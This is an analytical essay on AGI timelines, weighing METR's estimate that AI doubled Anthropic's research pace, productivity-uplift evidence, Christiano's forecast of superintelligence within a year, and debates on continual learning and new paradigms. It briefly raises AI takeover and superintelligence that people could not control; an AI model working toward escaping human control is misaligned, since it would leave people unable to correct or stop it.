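METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the pace has risen to only 1.3, and 2.1 times if it has risen to 3.

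METR couldn't test AI's effect by running Anthropic without it for a year, so it tried to rule out other causes of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says these could not explain why it has lasted so long. The timing also fits AI being the cause, since the line on the chart steepens at about the time when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, for example by letting them try ten ideas at once and keep whatever worked.

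None of this is strong evidence alone. The timing would look much the same if a new training method had made Claude better at long coding tasks and at everything else the index measures. Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, which came from a change in how companies train AI, not from AI doing the research. In the spring, Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible for Mythos, the first model to break clearly from the old trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the models of the time, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*.

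This is consistent with METR's position that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But the two headline numbers describe different things, since the 1.9 covers a whole year, including a jump that people apparently produced, while the 80% describes the end of that year. The case for AI as the main cause therefore rests heavily on the last few models, which are unreleased, and on the redacted evidence.

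Toby Ord has made the best-known objection to the 1.9 figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress on the test scores was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference between the two figures is roughly half a year's progress at the old pace, so for Ord to be right, the larger run must have added about six months of progress. That is plausible, and METR's finding about compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can put an unusually large share of its training compute into one model while the total grows steadily. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left in. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers have to take this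 on trust.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Ramez Naam argued in the spring that, with Mythos, Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them without any speed-up in the field as a whole. Mowshowitz replied in thezvi that Claude models have always done relatively badly on this index, and that it is real progress if they stop doing so. METR suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation against public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced by that result.

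Anthropic has already passed its rivals, so the next year should show whether its faster progress came from catching up with them. For now, OpenAI's report of only a small increase in its own pace of research is a reason for caution. If AI assistance could double the pace of research, OpenAI should have seen a similar increase with its comparable models, unless Anthropic uses AI much more effectively.

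### What AI does for the people who use it

Other evidence comes from measuring how much more individual researchers and engineers get done with AI. The most rigorous study is also the least favorable to AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers estimated how long each task would take before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. METR then measured AI's effect by comparing actual times with the estimates.

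In the trial, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The trial provides little evidence about how much today's agents speed up work, because it used tools from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. It still shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

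METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) revises the finding. Newer models seem to speed developers up, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Developers who gain most from AI may refuse to join a trial that could forbid it, or may leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI. Both make the study underestimate AI's benefit. It has also become harder to measure how long each task takes, because developers can run several agents on different tasks at once.

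Most of the remaining evidence is self-reports, which have climbed steeply. According to the forum user wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's uplift is not the same as the company's.

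METR had been just as sceptical of survey answers that supported the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's February risk report played down the danger from automated research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could fully automate it.

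In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the October polls are off by the same factor, their figure of 12 should be 8. The error may well be larger now, because people find it hard to imagine doing by hand what an agent does overnight, and nobody would have bothered with many of those tasks before.

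Counting merged code avoids relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled research output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If extra code is instead almost useless without more of the other work, output still doubles, because coding now takes hardly any time and researchers can spend their whole day on the other work.

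These calculations assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If half of the new code is padding, the effective increase is fourfold and the first version gives an uplift of 2. If three-quarters is padding, the uplift is 1.4. A reader of Kwa's post raised a related objection, that code that is easier to produce lets a team test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His result is a reasonable guess at the uplift, and is much lower than the polls' estimates.

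Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research that Claude leads under human supervision. It rose from almost nothing in February to about a quarter in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Todd extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is very weak because it relies on half a year of self-graded data, and the remaining three-quarters of the research may be harder to hand over than the first quarter. Researchers interviewed by METR described a more modest role for AI, saying that it mainly assists them but shows early signs of making larger contributions alone.

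### How a twelvefold uplift can fit a doubled pace

Even if the polls are accurate, staff being 12 times as productive doesn't imply that progress is 12 times as fast. Algorithmic progress rises less than in proportion to research labour, and the rest of progress comes from growth in computing power, which better researchers don't speed up.

Earlier estimates allow a rough calculation of how much extra research labour would speed up AI progress. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula, 900 times as much research labour makes algorithmic progress 15 times as fast, which is equivalent to raising the increase in labour to the power of 0.4. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, algorithms contribute about 46% of the growth in effective compute. Multiplying research labour by u then makes overall progress 0.54 + 0.46 × u^0.4 times as fast.

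| Uplift to researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

An uplift of 12 is therefore compatible with an overall acceleration of less than 2. The table also shows a tension in the evidence. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7, which in this calculation requires an uplift of about 10, close to the figures from the polls that METR distrusts. Kwa's lower uplift figures of 2 to 3 would give a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, which matches the bottom of METR's range.

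Three explanations are possible. Progress may respond more strongly to labour than the formula assumes, at least on the easily checked tasks that the AECI measures. The true uplift may be nearer 10 than 3. Or AI may be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between them, but it fits an AI contribution at the lower end of METR's range at least as well as one in the middle. Someone who has seen the redacted pages might reasonably disagree.

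### Christiano's argument for very near dates

Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he concluded from this evidence that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

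Christiano adds an analogy with mathematics to the evidence of measured acceleration. In October AI produced a surge of new mathematics that in his view surpassed the previous decade. At a lecture in Toronto, he asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). The two fields have a lot in common, and the companies are investing far more in automating AI research than in mathematics. He therefore expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He also sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

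METR's findings on bottlenecks give this some support. It found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it could not rule out progress getting much faster within six months. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

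The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weakest in how easily results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof in moments at almost no cost, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Testing whether a training method helps a large model requires training one, which takes chips and weeks of time. Christiano grants that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but thinks the extra investment may compensate. That investment can buy more chips without shortening each experiment. The surge in mathematics still shows that AI can go very quickly from being a useful assistant to producing results that experts could not, which counts against the assumption that such a change must take years.

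At twice the old pace, the next 12 months will bring two years' worth of progress. If the pace also doubles every six months, they will bring a little over four years' worth. Rodriguez illustrates two years of progress at the old pace with Claude, which in late 2023 was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, Anthropic said that it could work alone for more than 30 hours on building an app. Another four years' worth of progress would be a very large change, but whether it would lead to superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is, which the AECI can't show. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within a year only if it is already close or if progress accelerates much more sharply than METR measured.

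Patel also asked in the interview why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Both can be true because nobody can yet buy the models that account for the latest gains, and companies have been short of chips to serve their customers. But if models improve twice as fast on tests for several years and customers don't pay for the difference, the tests are measuring something of limited value. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises the same doubt by comparing benchmarks with real assignments at OpenAI and Google.

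Christiano told his Toronto audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases yields a probability for an AI takeover, and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion. His one-in-three estimate for superintelligence looks like the same kind of judgement, though a serious one from someone who knows the field well. The evidence gives good reason not to treat the possibility as remote, but much weaker reason to accept any particular number. Mowshowitz, who is himself alarmed, worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case, although past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

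### A faster pace and a loop that sustains itself

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the pace of progress might double once and then stay constant. We would expect this if AI made coding nearly effortless but didn't speed up the rest of research. METR's headline comparison can't rule this out, because it measures one slope before October 2025 and one after, and a constant slope after the change means steady progress at a higher speed. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even without more staff or chips. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, and nobody knows what the pace would have been if it had stayed constant.

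The calculation behind the table suggests that researchers' uplift would have to rise from 12 to about 110 for the overall pace to double again, from 1.8 to 3.6, with computing power growing as it does now. The calculation ignores that improvements tend to get harder to find, which would raise the required uplift further. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 110 means that the work people still do themselves takes less than 1% of the time the whole job once took. The present kind of assistance could hardly achieve that while Claude leads only a quarter of the research. AI would have to take over nearly all of it, including choosing what to try and judging whether it worked.

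Uplift might still reach 110 quickly. Going from 12 to 110 takes a little over three doublings, and the figure in polls at Anthropic doubled in a few months. If the polls are right and the trend continues, uplift would reach 110 in roughly a year. If the true uplift is 3, reaching 110 takes more than five doublings, and nobody has measured the current uplift well.

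## What an account of general intelligence must show

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI research might improve only the abilities that companies know how to test. AI could then write code far better than people and still be unable to run a hospital ward or found a new science. A forecaster who predicts AGI from rising scores has to show that the training behind those scores also produces abilities that no test covers.

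A mechanistic account would name the abilities that general intelligence needs and explain how current training produces them, or why it can't. It would also predict something that rival accounts don't. The predictions that models will keep improving and that they will still have weaknesses don't meet this last requirement, because nearly everyone expects both.

### How far training can reach

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski disagree about this step. Demski gives about a 60% chance of AI that outperforms people at almost everything by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gives less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current kind of work will lead to AGI by then. He accepts that AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, but asks what justifies inferring that it will soon succeed at truly novel ones.

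Demski answers that each new training method has raised the ceiling on what models can learn. The first language models imitated human writing, so their ceiling was roughly what people could write in large amounts. Training on human ratings raised it to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised it to whatever a computer can grade, which may be far beyond human ability. Demski thinks later methods could approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from combining what people already know. An AI that reached that point would outperform experts at many things without any special creativity.

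This account explains why models have improved fastest at mathematics and coding. But Demski's argument doesn't show how quickly models will approach the ceiling, or what happens in work that nobody can grade.

The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls this last problem "benchmark bias". Anyone who builds an automatic test has to know in advance what counts as a solution, and a company can use the same criterion to train its models. Tests therefore tend to cover the work that present methods handle best. The post compares predicting transformative AI from such tests to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Canoe speeds would have helped predict the date only if canoes and spaceships lay on a single scale of progress.

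A commenter replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity, and that people already rely on such regularities without a full explanation, as they do with the link between computing power and a language model's errors. METR had also found similar trends for tidier and messier tasks. These points are a reasonable defence of extending the trend to similar work, but they give little support for extending it to inventing a new field of science, because even METR's messier tasks had answers that a program could score.

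### A theory of rising time horizons

One partly mechanistic theory starts from Toby Ord's observation that METR's data roughly fit a constant risk of failure. Suppose that a task has n steps and that an AI has a chance P of failing at each one. Its chance of completing the task is

(1 − P)ⁿ

If P, the failure rate per step, is 2%, the AI completes half of all 34-step tasks and 80% of 11-step tasks. When P is small, success falls to 50% at about 0.69/P steps, so halving P doubles the number of steps. Human working time matters in this theory only because longer tasks usually contain more steps.

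The theory then attributes the falling failure rate to growth in training data and practice. A model fails at steps unlike anything in its training, and companies have supplied exponentially more relevant examples. If the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data, exponential growth in data produces exponential growth in horizons. Wright's law improves on Moore's law in the same way, by replacing time with an input whose growth can speed up or slow down.

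This theory yields predictions that a trend line alone doesn't. If relevant data now grow tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, slowing data growth to fourfold a year would lengthen the doubling time to almost seven months, and slowing it to 1.5-fold would lengthen it to about 23 months. The theory also implies that practice in software and mathematics will help little with negotiation or medical discovery, which fits the much shorter horizons METR found for using a computer by sight.

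The simple formula implies that a model's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview give ratios above five. Tasks that differ in their risk of failure would produce such a gap, so the formula may only need refining. More importantly, the theory doesn't explain why models do better when they reason for longer before answering. If models are acquiring general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, horizons should also rise in kinds of work where companies have added little data. Measuring horizons in such work would help decide between the two explanations.

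### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel names continual learning as the main ability models lack. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play this way. A human editor, by contrast, improves over months by noticing small things.

The reason models don't keep learning while people use them is fairly well understood. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model stores what it knows in numerical weights spread across the network. Adjusting those weights to teach it something new can overwrite older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain avoids this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while another region changes slowly. Companies therefore train models in large batches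 and keep the weights fixed during use.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In replies, Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects automated coders to speed up the research needed to get there. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap between AI and human learning is a matter of degree. People learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both.

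Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument from how AI companies behave. They pay to train models in specific skills, such as using Excel or a web browser. This training would be wasted if models could soon learn on the job, and if they can't, AGI isn't close. One reply is that the companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve continual learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an automated researcher wouldn't need training in skills such as making consultants' slides.

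The companies' spending is weak evidence, however. A company that thought continual learning was two years away would still train its models to use Excel if customers would pay for that this year. Its spending suggests only that it doesn't expect a solution before the investment pays off.

Insiders disagree about how hard the problem is. According to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a "satisfying" solution in 2026, but that word is vague enough that his forecast will be hard to score. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes one public attempt, a Google prototype called Hope. Different parts of its network update at different speeds. Hope beat a standard design on tests of language and common sense,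 but IBM's Gabe Goodhart judged that the results did not resolve the forgetting problem.

Models may also be able to learn on the job without changing their weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this possibility, although Patel doubts the companies' approach. A model can learn within a session from whatever fits in its context window, the text it can consider at once. If the window could hold six months of work, the model might learn a job as a new employee does and keep the knowledge in the window.

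### Learning from few examples

Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. Defenders of current methods reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the relevant measure is how quickly a model learns within a session.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this. It puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the AI must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among the leading models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

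The March result did not prove that language models can't learn new rules, as the September scores showed within six months. The gap between the two September scores also suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what the model had already found out, which engineers can improve without a new theory of learning. But OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, and benchmark bias still favours games in which a computer can recognise success. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

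Learning efficiently during training is a separate matter. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for a few years no language model would match the best models of the time using 300 times less data. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that leading models perform much better. Demski had expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible with so little data, and he noted that the entrants had small budgets. The BabyLM results are therefore evidence against a fixed barrier at GPT-2's level, but they don't show that the method would work for much stronger models.

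AI may not need to learn as efficiently as humans to be transformative. Greenblatt expects companies to fully automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to soon reach 10²⁷, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that used this much computing as efficiently as a brain would probably be far beyond human level, so AGI requires less than human efficiency.

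### Work that a computer can't grade

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". AI companies are mainly betting that this will stop mattering if they train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings. They expect the models to pick up general skills, such as making progress on a vague project for weeks despite mistakes. Supporters point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared when companies trained larger models.

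In his essay on learning on the job, Patel raises a puzzle for this view. AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a website. He thinks a skill also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it in identical simulations. A company can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, and building imitation websites for them to practise on takes a lot of human labour.

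If Patel is right, AI will advance fastest where practice is easy to set up and will spread slowly elsewhere. However, models that are good at coding could build many of the practice sites themselves, and scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, roughly tripled during 2025. The difficulty with computer use may therefore prove temporary. A patient's recovery or a company's five-year strategy is harder to simulate because nobody knows the rules well enough.

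In a review of the evidence recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) ranked the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers are trying to measure this gap by giving agents real projects. Wiblin describes a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. CRUX's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a trial in which an agent had to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves many steps besides writing code. Such trials are too few and too varied to show a trend, so forecasters can't yet tell whether performance on messy work lags by a fixed number of years or is falling further behind.

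### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important missing ability is forming ideas for oneself, which he calls "originariness". A child works out what a chair is largely independently and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model learns about chairs from people who already had the concept. He also argues that human texts mostly record finished ideas and leave out the many false starts and small mental adjustments that produced them, so a model that imitates the texts doesn't learn how to come up with the ideas.

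Demski thinks models already do this a little. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replies that the model merely attached a label to concepts it already had. This looks to Demski like a "god of the gaps" argument, in which whatever AI can't yet do is treated as the essence of intelligence.

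A definition fixed in advance would help. In an earlier discussion, Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT) said he would look for understanding deep enough to find new analogies and adapt an idea to new constraints. He admitted he couldn't define this precisely, but he also predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians.

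Recent mathematics is relevant to this prediction but does not settle it. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. In 2025, Demski found that when he asked models for new proofs, the results typically contained a hidden basic error, often assuming the conclusion. He found that newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. Correct proofs of open conjectures, including the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, show that this weakness was not permanent.

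But people had already stated these problems and knew what would count as a solution. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* noted in advance that famous open problems are unusual in this way, and that solving them would be less impressive than answering questions that nobody had yet made precise. Benson-Tilsen's prediction concerns concepts, so a better test is whether mathematicians start using definitions that AI introduced. Some such definitions may be hidden in the new proofs, and mathematicians could take years to decide which are worth keeping.

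### Research judgement

The best evidence on research judgement is the Princeton team's trial, reported in detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

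The agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can do research, companies could improve it quickly by using its judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers in the test were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewer a mixture of good and bad papers would show whether it can tell them apart, and would cost far less than another six-day trial.

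The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. A repeat of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't unique to one company's model. Newer models may still do better. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score.

That uncertainty matters to Demski's second argument, that AI needn't be creative to bring superintelligence soon. If it does the laborious parts of research, people will have more time to think of new methods. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would help but doubts that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thinks most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind in their lifetime, so giving them more time wouldn't produce proportionally more of these ideas. Demski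 answers that past advances in AI came mostly from scaling and trying things out, and he sees no reason to expect the remaining ones to be so different.

### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Some sceptics think that no amount of extra training will turn language models into AGI. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes two of their views. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Alexander argues that even if they are right, AGI may not be far off, because a new paradigm could arrive soon.

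Alexander's arithmetic uses Lindy's rule, which gives the next breakthrough of a given size a 25% chance of arriving within a third of the time that has passed since the last one. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Writing nine years later, he gives an equally large breakthrough a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The table applies the same rule to other breakthroughs on his list.

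| Size of breakthrough needed | Last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer neural network | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

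The result therefore depends almost entirely on how big the missing idea is, which is what the two sides disagree about. If it is a breakthrough the size of the transformer, the argument shows that nobody can dismiss AGI within five years, but the chance is still well below half even if everything else goes smoothly.

The calculation also assumes that the next breakthrough of the right size will supply what AGI is missing. If only half of such breakthroughs would, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12%. If AGI needs several new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, the wait is longer still. He compares extrapolating from language models to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage go from one to two to four to eight and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies.

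Alexander expects little delay between a new idea and its full use. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This is plausible if the new method runs well on the same chips and can learn from existing data. A method that learned from robots or from years of office work would need new data first. He also thinks the rule is too cautious, because the field has far more researchers than before and will soon have help from AI. He may be right, but most of those researchers are improving language models, and Alexander himself says companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while the old one still pays.

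### Who has to prove what

Benson-Tilsen argues that the burden of proof falls on people with short timelines. He says general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, which a computer program doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Without strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas, he thinks our beliefs about the date should be fairly uninformed, which implies "smeared out, aka 'long', timelines".

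Demski agrees that some ideas are needed but objects that the comparison proves too little. Piles of steel don't become bridges by themselves, he argues, but bridges aren't far off when engineers are trying to build them. He also points out that he can talk to his computer much as he would to a person. Benson-Tilsen answers that people should conclude both that AI is more general than they expected and that conversation takes less general intelligence than they expected.

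Patel makes a similar case for moving the goalposts. In 2020, he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had thought. This is a legitimate way to learn from a failed prediction, but a sceptic can repeat it indefinitely. It remains informative only if the sceptic names the next missing ability before AI acquires it and accepts that acquiring it would count in favour of an earlier date. Patel has named continual learning in advance, but he also expects that in 2030, after substantial progress on it, he will find that something else is missing.

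Sceptics who claim that AGI is far away need a mechanism too. Poor performance today isn't one, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Catastrophic forgetting comes closest because researchers know what causes it, but it would delay AGI only if neither longer context windows nor new designs could get round it, which nobody has shown. Supporters of short timelines can describe ways round each known weakness, but that doesn't show that the list of weaknesses is complete. Demski replies that developers can keep trying until they succeed, which is true, but it implies that AGI is achievable without settling when developers will achieve it.

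When neither side has a mechanism, forecasts should spread the probability of AGI over a wide range of dates, which doesn't imply that it will arrive late. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to a hundred years gives a 35% chance of AGI within five years, while spreading it evenly over the next hundred years gives 5%. Someone could choose either distribution and claim to be uninformed. Justifying Demski's 60% requires evidence that the missing abilities are nearly within reach, and justifying a figure as low as Benson-Tilsen's 4% requires evidence that they aren't.
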